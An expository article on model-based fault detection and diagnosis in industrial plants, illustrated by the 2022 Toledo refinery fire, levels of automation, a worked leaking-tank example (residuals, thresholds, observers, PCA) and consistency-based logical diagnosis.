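# How automated supervisory systems take over monitoring and fault diagnosis from human operators

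## What operators do and what software can take over

Refineries, power stations, aircraft and spacecraft run under automatic control most of the time. A human operator watches the system and is responsible for acting when it behaves abnormally. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to give part of this work to supervisory systems, which are programs that sit above the basic control loops and contain an explicit system model. The model describes how the parts of the system behave and connect, in a form that a computer can use to calculate or reason. A supervisory system can monitor the whole plant, work out what has gone wrong, and recommend a remedy or carry one out.

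### One abnormal event

On September 20, 2022, a fire at a refinery in Oregon, Ohio, killed two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reconstructs the day almost minute by minute. A leak that morning had forced the staff to shut down one unit and bypass another, the coker gas plant. This left only one outlet for naphtha, a light and flammable fraction of crude oil. Around 5 p.m. a control-room operator cut the flow of light crude to the main distillation tower, thinking it was too high with the downstream unit out of action. The abrupt change upset the tower, and the drum that collects naphtha from its top went from 65 to 89 percent full in less than two minutes. The operators had no clear instructions for this. They knew that an overfull drum could send liquid into a compressor and shut down yet another unit, so they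 searched their screens for spare capacity, and one of them opened a valve to the bypassed gas plant.

The naphtha filled a tower there, and by 6:09 it was overflowing through an open bypass line into a drum that normally held only fuel gas for the furnaces. A control-room operator noticed the drum's level alarm at 6:16 and radioed colleagues outside to drain it as fast as they could. They thought the liquid was a mixture of water and amine, a chemical that strips hydrogen sulfide from gas. One of the level gauges was calibrated for that mixture, which is denser than naphtha, so it stuck at about 67 percent while the drum was full, and it dropped to zero when someone opened a bleed valve beside it. Shortly before 6:39, two of the outside workers began releasing liquid from a larger valve onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46. A control-room operator did not realise where the naphtha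 was coming from until 7:04, and then closed the valve to the gas plant.

The work in that hour had four parts: noticing that something was wrong, finding the cause, choosing a remedy and carrying it out. Noticing took seven minutes from the first rise in the fuel gas drum, and the remedy that worked was a single valve movement. Finding the cause took 55 minutes, and in the meantime people acted on a wrong idea of what was in the drum.

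The operators also faced 3,712 alarms in the twelve hours before the fire. According to AIHA (2024), an association of occupational health specialists, alarms peaked at 281 in ten minutes, while a person can respond to about ten in that time. The Chemical Safety Board judged that with fewer alarms, operators might have traced the naphtha and stopped it. This can't be verified, but it is plausible. The instruments had recorded levels rising in one vessel after another, and nobody had time to connect the readings.

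### The layer between control and protection

Two kinds of automation were running all day. One was regulatory control, the basic automatic loops that hold quantities such as level, flow or temperature at their set values. When the operator cut the light crude, a pump on the heavy-crude line automatically sped up to keep the total flow constant. The loop worked as designed, but it helped cause the upset because it controlled the amount of oil and not its composition.

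The protective system is independent equipment that shuts a process down or makes it safe when some quantity crosses a fixed limit. Relief valves on the distillation tower opened several times that day to let off pressure, but neither they nor the safety trips on the furnaces kept liquid out of the fuel gas. Protective equipment can also cause faults. The morning's leak began when a relief valve on another unit opened and shut so violently that the vibration broke a drain pipe.

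The Chemical Safety Board defines an abnormal situation as a disturbance that the basic control system cannot cope with. Operators have to deal with such a disturbance until it reaches a protective limit. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) described the same division of work in nuclear power stations. Electronics triggered the emergency safeguards in extreme cases, while operators took the follow-up actions and managed less threatening failures on their own.

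Nearly twenty years later this had changed little in the chemical industry. Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues (2003) wrote in *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis* that computers had taken over opening and closing valves, but responding to abnormal events was still "largely a manual activity". The reasons they give for its difficulty also help explain why it stayed manual for so long. A level controller needs one measurement, a set value and something to adjust, and a protective trip needs a limit and a fixed response. Diagnosis has to quickly cover everything from a failed pump to slow fouling, in a plant that may deliver 1,500 readings every few seconds, some of them missing or wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy had argued that automation is also difficult because in unusual circumstances engineers often cannot write down the equations of the system, or even the criteria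 for judging one outcome better than another.

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues also support the case for automation with industrial statistics that attribute about 70 percent of accidents to human error. But such counts include many situations in which a designer had left people a task they could hardly do. The Ohio fire would count as human error because the Chemical Safety Board found that operators caused it by opening valves and removing a flange. Yet the Board also listed the alarm flood and the refinery's over-reliance on human intervention among the contributing factors.

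The control engineer Rolf Isermann (2005), in *Model-based fault-detection and diagnosis*, distinguishes three functions that automation above the basic loops can perform:

- Monitoring checks measured quantities against tolerances and raises alarms for the operator.
- Automatic protection goes further and starts a countermeasure by itself when the process reaches a dangerous state.
- Supervision with fault diagnosis calculates features from the measurements, looks for changes in them, infers the fault and decides on a response.

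Checks against fixed limits are simple and reliable, which Isermann counts as their great advantage. But they react only after a quantity has moved a long way, and they usually reveal little about the cause. He therefore wants supervision with fault diagnosis to catch small faults early, to cover sensors and actuators as well as the process, and to keep working while the plant changes state. It should also find faults inside closed control loops, where regulatory control tends to hide them. If a tank leaks, its level controller lets in more liquid, so the level stays where it should be and no alarm sounds. To find the leak, an operator or a program has to compare the inflow with the outflow. Model-based software does this by computing a residual, the difference between what a model predicts and what the instruments measure.

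A fault is an unpermitted change in a component, such as a leak, a stuck valve or a biased sensor, and it may or may not lead to a loss of function. (Venkatasubramanian and colleagues use the word for the symptom, such as a high temperature, and call the underlying cause a malfunction.) Detection establishes that a fault is present. Localisation, which engineers usually call isolation, establishes which component is faulty, and diagnosis adds the kind of fault and, where possible, its size. A recovery action is a command that keeps the faulty system running or brings it to a safe state. The overflow in Ohio came from a valve that someone had opened, not from a broken part, but the steps were the same. The level alarm detected the problem, tracing the flow back to the valve localised it, and closing the valve was the recovery action.

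A diagnostic program normally produces a set of candidate faults, and rarely one certain answer. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point to a trade-off in the size of this set. A longer list is more likely to contain the true fault but is less useful to an operator in a hurry.

### Who acts when nobody answers

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the operator's role in such systems supervisory control. The supervisor here is the person, although the term "supervisory system" refers to software. Sheridan and Hennessy compare the operator to a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. The operator plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer also closes a control loop by itself, acting on new information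 with only general authorisation from the person. In a looser sense, it may just condense data for display or turn a broad command into detailed ones. They argue that in both cases the computer needs an internal model of the system's structure, logic and dynamics to help intelligently, and that the same model can be used for control, for trying out possible actions and for diagnosing failures.

How much authority the computer has can vary a great deal within this arrangement. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed a scale of ten levels. Its wording has changed over the years. The best-known version appears in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and in paraphrase it runs:

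| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
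| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and implementing it. These correspond roughly to the operator's noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a plant may automate analysis almost completely and leave every decision to people. Researchers often combine stage and level into a single degree of automation, which describes how much of the work across the four stages the machine does and with how much authority.

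Suppose the Ohio refinery had had a program that could infer from valve positions and liquid levels that naphtha was reaching the fuel gas drum through the gas plant. At level 4, the program would display this diagnosis and suggest closing the valve, and the operator would decide whether to do so. At level 6, it would announce that it would close the valve in thirty seconds unless someone objected. At level 7, it would close the valve and then report it. The program would use the same model and reasoning and reach the same diagnosis at all three levels.

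The important boundary, between levels 5 and 6, separates assistance from delegated control. In assistance, software detects, diagnoses or recommends, and a person decides. In delegated control, software decides and acts, while a person is informed, can veto, or is absent. If nobody responds, the software takes no action up to level 5 but acts from level 6 upwards. A wrong diagnosis at level 4 does harm only if an operator believes it, whereas at level 7 it shuts a valve on a healthy plant. But a correct diagnosis at level 4 is useless if no one reads it. When 281 alarms arrive in ten minutes, an operator would probably miss a thirty-second chance to veto at level 6, and the arrangement would work like level 7.

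### What the scale leaves out

A scale like this suggests that a designer can move pieces of work from the person to the machine without changing the rest of the job. Critics object that the rest of the job does change. An operator who no longer diagnoses faults sees less of the plant's behaviour, gets less practice, and has the new task of judging whether the software is right. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves acknowledged that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

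Practitioners have also found that real automation does not fit on a single scale of levels. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) gives examples. Several airlines wrote rigid levels into their cockpit policies and dropped them after trying them, because pilots use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently and in different combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody did. Jamieson and Skraaning consider it guesswork to assign one level to the automation of a process plant, where protective trips, controllers and scripted procedures interlock. They add that the scale does not help with questions designers face, such as whether a control-room crew should deal with one automated agent or many, and which crew member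 should talk to it.

Sheridan's answer to critics is that he and Verplank never meant the scale to guide design. According to his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Canellas and Haga (2020) also quote him as saying that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation". This is a fair defence of the 1978 scale, but it is harder to extend to the 2000 model, which Sheridan co-authored, because that paper offered an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

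Researchers also dispute whether the degree of automation predicts how well people cope when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a meta-analysis of 18 studies in which a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people worse off when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning had objected that only four of those studies used anyone other than students, and they found no such effect in their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Wickens and colleagues reply that in the nuclear experiment a valve in the plant failed while the software aid kept working, so the experiment did not test what happens when the aid itself fails. They concede that whether their finding applies to real control rooms remains an open question.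 The dispute does not affect the distinction between assistance and delegated control, which depends on who has authority to act.

How a given plant should divide work between operators and software is partly an empirical question, and different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of it. Theory can establish which faults a model can reveal from a given set of sensors, and what conditions must hold before a program may act on its conclusion. Tests on simulated faults, where the tester already knows the cause, measure how often software finds it. Spacecraft flights test the same methods when the software has real authority and no one is close enough to step in, and industrial use shows what companies will delegate when their own equipment is at stake. Experiments with operators measure how people respond to correct and incorrect advice. Studies of skill bear on the psychologist Lisanne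 Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes the human abilities it relies on in an emergency. Accident investigations reconstruct how people and machines misread real faults, though mostly in cases that ended badly. Rules and operators' own accounts show which duties still belong to a person.

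## Theory: detecting a fault by comparing a model with measurements

A residual is the difference between a measurement and the model's prediction. It would stay at zero in a healthy plant if the model were perfect and the instruments had no noise. Neither condition ever holds, so diagnosis requires a rule for how large a residual must be to count as evidence of a fault, and a way to trace that evidence to a component.

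### A leaking tank

A single open tank can illustrate most of the theory. It has a floor area of 2 m² and holds water to a depth of 1 m. Water flows in at 0.10 m³/min and leaves at the same rate through a valve at the bottom. Instruments measure the level h, the inflow q₁ and the outflow q₂.

Because water is conserved, the level has to change at a rate of (q₁ − q₂)/2 metres per minute. The residual compares this prediction with the change in the level reading:

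r₁ = (change in h per minute) − (q₁ − q₂)/2

In the healthy tank both terms are zero. Suppose the tank then leaks 0.02 m³/min. The level predicted from the flow meter readings stays constant, because the lost water passes through neither meter, but the measured level drops by 0.02/2 = 0.01 m each minute, so the residual becomes −0.01 m/min. Multiplying its magnitude by the tank's area gives the leak rate, provided that the fault is a leak. An outflow meter that reads 0.02 m³/min too low would produce the same residual.

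Aircraft and nuclear power stations often guard against faulty instruments by measuring the same quantity with three and rejecting a reading that disagrees with the other two. A residual replaces the extra instruments with a calculation from other measurements. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call this analytical redundancy, and call the use of extra instruments hardware redundancy.

### Setting the threshold

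Suppose noise makes r₁ fluctuate around zero with a standard deviation of 0.002 m/min. A common choice is to raise an alarm when the residual is more than three standard deviations from zero, a threshold of 0.006 m/min. A leak must reach 0.006 × 2 = 0.012 m³/min to move the average residual that far, so this can be treated as the smallest leak the test detects.

If the noise is Gaussian, a healthy residual lies more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27 percent of the time. Testing one tank every minute makes 1,440 tests a day and produces about four false alarms. If the noise is correlated from one minute to the next, the average stays the same but the alarms bunch together. A plant that ran the same test on each of 1,500 measured quantities would produce about 40 false alarms every ten minutes, four times as many as a person can respond to.

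Raising the threshold to four standard deviations cuts false alarms to one every eleven days but raises the smallest detectable leak to 0.016 m³/min. Even a leak of the smallest detectable size can be missed. With the three-sigma threshold, a leak of exactly 0.012 m³/min puts the average residual on the threshold, so noise hides the leak in half of the tests. The same threshold detects the leak of 0.02 m³/min, which lies five standard deviations from zero, with a probability of 98 percent per test. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), a survey, gives the three-sigma threshold a "detection probability" of 99.7 percent. That figure is actually the share of healthy residuals that stay inside the threshold, while the chance of detecting a fault depends on the fault's size.

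Designers can get a better trade-off by using several readings together. In *OperAItor*, a study of automated fault handling in a simulated chemical plant, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) confirm a fault only after three threshold crossings in a row. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, that rule would reduce the tank's false alarms to about one a century. It would also increase the average time to confirm a leak of 0.012 from two minutes to 14.

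For small, lasting faults it is better to accumulate the evidence. Larsson, Åslund and colleagues (2010), in *Fault Isolation for an Industrial Gas Turbine with a Model-Based Diagnosis Approach*, use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

T(k) = max(0, T(k−1) + |R(k)| − ν)

R is the quantity under test at step k, and ν is an allowance about as large as R is when there is no fault. The allowance mostly cancels the noise, while a persistent fault raises the total until it crosses a limit. For a leak of 0.006 m³/min, half the nominal minimum, the three-sigma test needs about 15 minutes to detect the fault. A cumulative sum of the downward residuals, with an allowance of 0.0015 and a limit of 0.010 m/min, needs about seven minutes and gives roughly one false alarm a week. Faster detection still means more false alarms, but the trade-off is much better than with the three-sigma test.

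### Observers, parity equations and parameter estimation

The mass balance was easy to write because the tank has only one internal quantity, its level, and an instrument measures it. In a reactor or a turbine, many important quantities have no instrument. Engineers therefore describe the system by a state x, which collects all the internal quantities, together with known inputs u and measurements y. For a linear system that advances in steps of time,

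x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k),  y(k) = C x(k)

where the matrices A, B and C hold the physics. There are three classic ways to get a residual from such a model.

A **state observer** is a copy of the model that runs alongside the plant and receives a correction at each step. In the form that Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals*, give for it, slightly simplified,

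r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k),  x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k)

Here x̂ is the estimated state, and the gain L sets how strongly each residual corrects it. For the tank, x̂ is an estimated level, which the observer updates from the two flow readings. With L = 0.2 and a leak of 0.02 m³/min, the residual obeys r(k+1) = 0.8 r(k) − 0.01. It reaches two thirds of its final value in five minutes and settles at −0.05 m, where the predicted level is 5 cm above the real one. A smaller gain would make that gap larger but slower to appear, and would magnify the effect of a constant flow-meter error by the same factor. The Kalman filter is an observer whose gain is calculated from the noise statistics to minimise the expected error of the estimate.

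**Parity equations** get rid of the unknown state instead of estimating it. Over a short window, the stacked measurements Y depend on the starting state x and the stacked inputs U:

Y = O x + T U

The designer looks for a matrix W with W O = 0. Multiplying by W removes x and leaves the residual r = W (Y − T U). For two successive level readings, W subtracts the first from the second, and the result is the mass balance r₁. Setting L = 1 in the observer gives the same formula. More generally, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that observers and parity equations lead to equivalent residuals once the designer has fixed the properties that the residuals should have.

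**Parameter estimation** works the other way round. It takes the measurements as given and asks which physical constants would best explain them. Outflow through the tank's valve follows q₂ = c√h, and c is 0.10 when the valve is clean, with flow in m³/min and level in metres. The least-squares estimate from a run of readings is

ĉ = Σ q₂√h / Σ h

If ĉ drifts down to 0.09, the valve has lost a tenth of its capacity. This approach suits faults that change how the plant behaves, such as fouling or friction, whereas parity equations suit faults that add an offset to a signal, such as a biased sensor. But estimation needs the plant's operating conditions to change, because while the level stays at 1 m, a valve that has lost a tenth of its capacity and a meter that reads 0.01 m³/min too low give identical data.

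In *Model-based fault-detection and diagnosis*, Isermann applied both approaches together to the electric motor that drives a cabin-pressure valve on a passenger aircraft. His program estimated the motor's resistance, magnetic flux and friction, and calculated four parity residuals from the same few measurements. When the voltage stays constant, he recommends relying on the parity equations to detect a fault and then briefly applying a test signal to identify it.

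### When a controller hides the leak

So far nobody has controlled the level. Left alone, the leaking tank would sink for about half an hour before it reached a low-level alarm set 20 cm down. Now add a controller that adjusts the inflow to keep the level at 1 m. When the leak starts, the controller opens the inlet valve until 0.12 m³/min flows in, and the level returns to its set value. A level alarm never sounds. The residual, however, compares a steady level with flows that should be raising it:

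r₁ = 0 − (0.12 − 0.10)/2 = −0.01 m/min

This is the same value as before, because the mass balance uses both the level and the inflow, and the controller has made the fault show up in the inflow instead of the level.

Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can camouflage a failure by counteracting the changes that would reveal it. This lasts only until the controller reaches its limit. If the inlet valve can pass at most 0.15 m³/min, the controller can hold the level steady despite any leak up to 0.05 m³/min. With a larger leak, the level falls because the valve cannot open any further.

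A controller can also turn a false reading into a real deviation. If the level sensor starts to read 20 cm too high, the controller drains the tank by 20 cm, and the display still shows the desired 1 m.

Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, detect faults from the controller's effort. They record how much control action a healthy loop needs for a given tracking error, and treat a lasting departure from that relation as a fault. In their simulations, the method detected gradual drifts well before performance declined. It needs no physical model of the plant, but it shows only that the loop is working harder, which could have causes other than a leak. They also review methods that inject a small disturbance to expose hidden faults, and caution that doing this during normal operation may compromise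 safety.

### Telling faults apart by their signatures

One residual can detect a leak but cannot distinguish it from a bad flow meter. The valve equation supplies a second residual:

r₂ = q₂ − c√h

Each fault changes some residuals but not others, and this pattern is the fault's signature. In the table, 1 means that the fault makes the residual nonzero, and 0 means that it does not.

| Fault | Mass balance r₁ | Valve equation r₂ |
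|---|---|---|
| Leak from the tank | 1 | 0 |
| Biased outflow sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Biased level sensor | 0 | 1 |
| Partly blocked valve | 0 | 1 |

A leak leaves r₂ at zero because the valve still passes the right flow for the level. A bias in the outflow sensor affects both residuals because both equations use its reading. A constant bias in the level sensor affects r₁ only in the minute when it appears, because r₁ uses only changes in level, but it makes the valve equation predict the wrong flow. A partly blocked valve passes less water, but the outflow meter records this correctly, so the mass balance still holds.

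The last two rows are identical, so the table cannot distinguish a biased level sensor from a partly blocked valve. The sign of the residual helps in some cases. A blockage always makes r₂ negative, so a positive r₂ points to a level sensor that reads too low. A sensor that reads too high also makes r₂ negative, and distinguishing it from a blockage requires changing the operating conditions or adding an instrument. For example, if each fault alone produces r₂ = −0.010 m³/min at a depth of 1 m, raising the water to 2 m changes the residual to −0.014 m³/min for the blockage and −0.007 m³/min for the sensor.

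Designers can also choose residuals from the start that give each fault a distinct signature. For an industrial gas turbine, Larsson and colleagues proposed one Kalman filter per sensor, with each filter using every sensor except its own. If a sensor fails, every filter that uses it gives wrong estimates, and only the filter that excludes it is unaffected. Two faults can still have very similar signatures. In Isermann's work on an aircraft motor, a change in electrical resistance and an offset in the voltage measurement differed in only one symptom, although his program eventually distinguished ten faults.

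Two simultaneous faults can be harder to detect than one because their effects on a residual can cancel. In *The Problem of Residual Compensation Effect*, Bartyś (2020) simulated a tank like this one, first without an outflow meter. This left a single residual, which a leak pushes down and a blocked outlet pushes up. When both faults grew slowly, the residual stayed within its threshold for more than twelve simulated hours, though each fault was already large enough to detect by itself. Adding an outflow meter gave each fault its own residual, so the faults no longer cancelled. The method still worked when Bartyś put the level under automatic control.

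His analysis assumes that the instruments never fail, which matters because a faulty meter can produce the same readings as a faulty tank. Suppose the example tank leaks 0.02 m³/min while a blockage cuts the outflow to 0.08. The level is steady, the inflow reads 0.10 and the outflow reads 0.08. A healthy tank whose outflow meter reads 0.02 too low gives the same three readings, so no program can distinguish the two cases from these readings alone. Logical methods of diagnosis can list both explanations or prefer the one with fewer faults.

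### Learning normal behaviour from data

Writing equations for a whole plant is expensive, and many plants have years of recorded data. Statistical methods use the records to learn how measurements normally vary together. The standard method is principal component analysis, or PCA. It scales each measurement by its usual spread, finds the directions in which the measurements vary most as a group, and keeps the first few. If z is a scaled set of readings and the columns of P are the directions kept, the position along those directions is t = zP. Two statistics then summarise each new set of readings:

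T² = t Λ⁻¹ tᵀ,  SPE = ‖z − tPᵀ‖²

Λ holds the normal variance along each direction. T² measures how far the readings have moved along the directions in which they usually vary. The squared prediction error (SPE, or Q) measures how far the readings depart from the usual relations between them.

In the tank with the controlled level, inflow and outflow rise and fall together. Suppose each normally varies around 0.10 m³/min with a standard deviation of 0.01, and their correlation is 0.98. PCA keeps one direction, in which both flows change equally. The leak raises the inflow to 0.12, which is only two standard deviations above normal and too little for a three-sigma alarm on that measurement. The outflow stays at 0.10. T² is 1.0, its ordinary value, but SPE is 2.0, a hundred times its normal average, because the two flows no longer match. If production rises instead and both flows go to 0.14,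 SPE is zero and T² is 16, far above its 99 percent limit of 6.6. That alarm would be false in practice, since the tank has no fault and its flows are just higher than they were in the training data.

The relation PCA finds is in effect the mass balance, but it holds only while the level is steady, so a tank that is filling normally would also set off the SPE alarm. The usual fix is to include earlier readings alongside the current ones, as the dynamic PCA in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) does with a lag of five seconds.

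The larger weakness is in locating the fault. Programs commonly rank measurements by how much each contributes to the alarm. For the leaking tank, the inflow and outflow contribute equally to SPE, so the ranking shows an operator that the two flows don't match, but not whether the cause is a leak or a bad meter. The physical equations could at least connect each mismatch to a short list of parts.

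Vyas and Mercangöz give a detailed recent example of how to set up such a monitor. It uses 34 process measurements and the outputs of eight controllers, so that it can detect the extra control effort that masks a fault. They trained it on 3,040 samples from simulated normal operation, including disturbances and runs at reduced throughput, and kept 23 directions. The textbook 99 percent limit for T² was 42.1, but they used 67.9, the value that one percent of the normal samples exceeded. The textbook formula assumes Gaussian data, which a plant with disturbances does not produce. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) also sets its limits from data, but uses data that were not used to fit the model. This guards against limits that are too tight because the model fits its training data more closely than new data.

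### Errors in the model

The equations in a physical model are general, but their parameter values are never exactly right. Li and colleagues point out that unknown inputs, model mismatch and faults all contribute to the residual. The residual alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

An error in the assumed noise is the simplest case. If the tank's residual has a standard deviation of 0.003 m/min instead of 0.002, the threshold of 0.006 is two standard deviations instead of three, and false alarms rise from four to about 66 a day. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2026) notes the same sensitivity to a wrong noise estimate in networks of vehicles.

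Systematic errors are harder to handle because averaging does not remove them. Suppose the two flow meters together can be off by 5 percent of the throughput. At 0.10 m³/min, this permanently shifts r₁ by up to 0.0025 m/min. To keep false alarms down, the designer has to widen the threshold to 0.0085 m/min. If the meter error offsets part of the leak, each test now detects a leak of 0.02 m³/min only about 30 percent of the time, down from 98 percent. A cumulative sum doesn't help, because it adds up the meter error too.

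A robust threshold is set high enough to prevent false alarms under the worst conditions the designer is willing to assume. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, a 2026 study of tampered sensors, calculates such a threshold from the largest possible disturbance and its largest possible effect on the residual. Because the worst case is rare, the threshold is usually higher than necessary. In the study's simulations of 1,000 randomly chosen systems, lowering it by a quarter often caused no significant increase in false alarms.

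An adaptive threshold changes with the operating conditions. If the tank's throughput ranges up to 0.20 m³/min, a fixed threshold has to allow for the meter error at full flow, so it is set at 0.011 m/min, which corresponds to a leak of 0.022 m³/min. An adaptive threshold of 0.006 + 0.025 q₁ has the same value at full flow, but at a throughput of 0.04 m³/min it can detect a leak of 0.014 m³/min. It improves detection only when throughput is below the maximum, and setting it requires knowing how the meter error grows with flow.

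The designer can also build a residual that is unaffected by a particular disturbance. An unknown-input observer does this by choosing its internal variables so that the disturbance cancels out of them. Each disturbance removed leaves less freedom to separate faults, and sometimes removing it also makes the residual insensitive to the fault. For example, rain falling into the open tank and water leaking out of it both change the level without passing through a meter, so a residual unaffected by the rain is also unaffected by the leak. The conditions for designing such a residual are stricter if it must also estimate the size of the fault, as *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) shows for a class of nonlinear systems.

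### What the theory guarantees

If the model of the tank is exact and noise never moves r₁ by more than 0.006 m/min, a threshold of 0.006 m/min gives no false alarms and detects every leak above 0.024 m³/min. That limit is twice the 0.012 m³/min that would reach the threshold without noise, because noise can offset part of the leak's effect. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it turns these guarantees into probabilities. If only one fault occurs at a time and it is on the designer's list, a unique signature identifies it. A fault whose signature is all zeros, such as a leak downstream of the outflow meter, disturbs neither residual and cannot be detected.

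The theory is useful before the software is installed, because it shows which faults a given set of instruments can reveal. Larsson and colleagues analysed a turbine model of about 800 equations using only a record of which variables appear in which equation. About 250 of the equations had no redundancy, so no residual could reveal a fault in them. The eight sensor faults of interest all lay in the redundant part, and each could be distinguished from the others. But this kind of analysis gives only the best case, because it ignores noise and the numerical values in the equations. Larsson and colleagues also warn that a nonlinear model can make the theoretical result hard to achieve in practice.

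Venkatasubramanian and colleagues are more sceptical about process plants. The methods they reviewed were mostly for linear models, but chemical processes are often strongly nonlinear. The methods treated uncertainty as something added to the signals, whereas in reality the plant's own parameters drift. Nobody could predict how often a diagnosis would be wrong, or be sure that the methods would detect a fault that had not been modelled. In the tank example, an inflow meter that reads 0.02 m³/min too high is missing from the table above but has the same signature as a leak. A program that modelled only the four faults in the table would report a leak and give its size, even though the tank was sound.

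## Theory: working out which component is faulty by logic

A signature table can identify only the faults that someone has entered in it. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed consistency-based diagnosis, also called diagnosis from first principles, which needs no list of faults. Its model describes only how each component behaves when it works, and the program looks for sets of components whose failure would explain the readings.

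Two papers in the same 1987 journal issue laid the foundations of this theory. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) supplied the definitions and proofs. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), a working program that had been tested on digital circuits.

### Conflicts and hitting sets

Reiter's theory starts from a list of components that can fail and a system description, which is a set of logical statements about how the components behave and connect. Each statement about behaviour applies only if the component is not abnormal, written ¬AB. For a multiplier m:

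MULTIPLIER(m) ∧ ¬AB(m) → out(m) = in₁(m) × in₂(m)

If m is a multiplier and is not abnormal, its output is the product of its inputs. The statement puts no restriction on an abnormal multiplier, which could produce any number at all. The last ingredient is the observations, which are the readings taken from the real system. If the observations contradict the assumption that every component works, at least one component is faulty. Three more definitions lead from there to the faulty ones:

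- A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the system description and the observations.
- A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each of them.
- A minimal diagnosis is a set of components with two properties. The contradiction disappears if exactly these components are abnormal and all others work, and no smaller set contained in it has the same effect.

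Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. Every conflict contains at least one faulty component, so a diagnosis must include at least one component from each conflict. Conversely, if a set includes a component from every conflict, the components outside it don't contain a whole conflict, so they could all be working.

A minimal diagnosis identifies the faulty components but not what is wrong with them. The literature calls this a diagnosis, but it is a localisation in the terms used for the tank.

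### Three multipliers and two adders

Both 1987 papers use the same small circuit as an example. Its five inputs are 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Multiplier M1 takes the first and third inputs, M2 the second and fourth, and M3 the third and fifth. Their outputs are X, Y and Z. Adder A1 computes F = X + Y, and adder A2 computes G = Y + Z. If every component works, X, Y and Z are all 6, and F and G are both 12. The measured values are F = 10 and G = 12.

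The prediction that F is 12 depends on M1, M2 and A1. Since the observed value is different, these three cannot all be working, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict.

The other conflict is harder to see because G has its expected value. Suppose M1 and A1 work. Then X is 6, and since F is 10, Y has to be 4. If M3 and A2 also work, Z is 6 and G should be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a conflict too. This argument doesn't use M2, and it runs backwards through A1, from the adder's output to one of its inputs.

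GDE finds such conflicts by storing, with every value it calculates, the components that the calculation relied on. After both measurements its records for the three internal quantities are:

| Quantity | Value | Follows if these components work |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | M1 |
| X | 4 | A1 and M2, or A1, A2 and M3 |
| Y | 6 | M2, or A2 and M3 |
| Y | 4 | A1 and M1 |
| Z | 6 | M3, or A2 and M2 |
| Z | 8 | A1, A2 and M1 |

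Y cannot be both 6 and 4. Combining the components used to calculate one value with those used to calculate the other gives both conflicts. If the program does not make some of these calculations, it finds fewer conflicts and leaves more candidates on its list than necessary, but it never wrongly eliminates one.

The next step is to find the minimal hitting sets. A1 and M1 each belong to both conflicts, so {A1} and {M1} are minimal diagnoses. M2 belongs only to the first conflict, so it must be paired with a component from the second. Pairing it with A1 or M1 would not give a minimal set, since each of those is enough alone. The other minimal diagnoses are therefore {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. In both pairs, M2 outputs 4 instead of 6, and the other faulty component happens to add the missing 2 to G.

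Reiter's algorithm finds the diagnoses without testing all 32 combinations of working and faulty components. It uses a theorem prover to find one conflict, such as {A1, M1, M2}, then checks for each member whether all the other components could be working. This is possible for A1 and M1 but not for M2, so the prover returns the second conflict, and the algorithm adds its members to M2 one at a time. The search takes six calls to the prover. The algorithm finds diagnoses with one component first, then those with two, so a user can stop it at any size. Reiter's original rules for shortening the search could miss a diagnosis, and a later paper corrected them.

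A diagnosis is minimal if it contains no other diagnosis, even if another has fewer faults. {A1} and {A2, M2} are both minimal because neither contains the other. Reiter argued against keeping only the diagnoses with the fewest faults, because that would discard plausible double faults.

The same reasoning applies to the leaking tank. A residual above its threshold means the readings contradict an equation, so the components the equation relies on form a conflict. The mass balance relies on a watertight tank, the level sensor and both flow meters. If the readings contradict only the mass balance, each of these four is a minimal diagnosis on its own, including the inflow meter, which was missing from the signature table.

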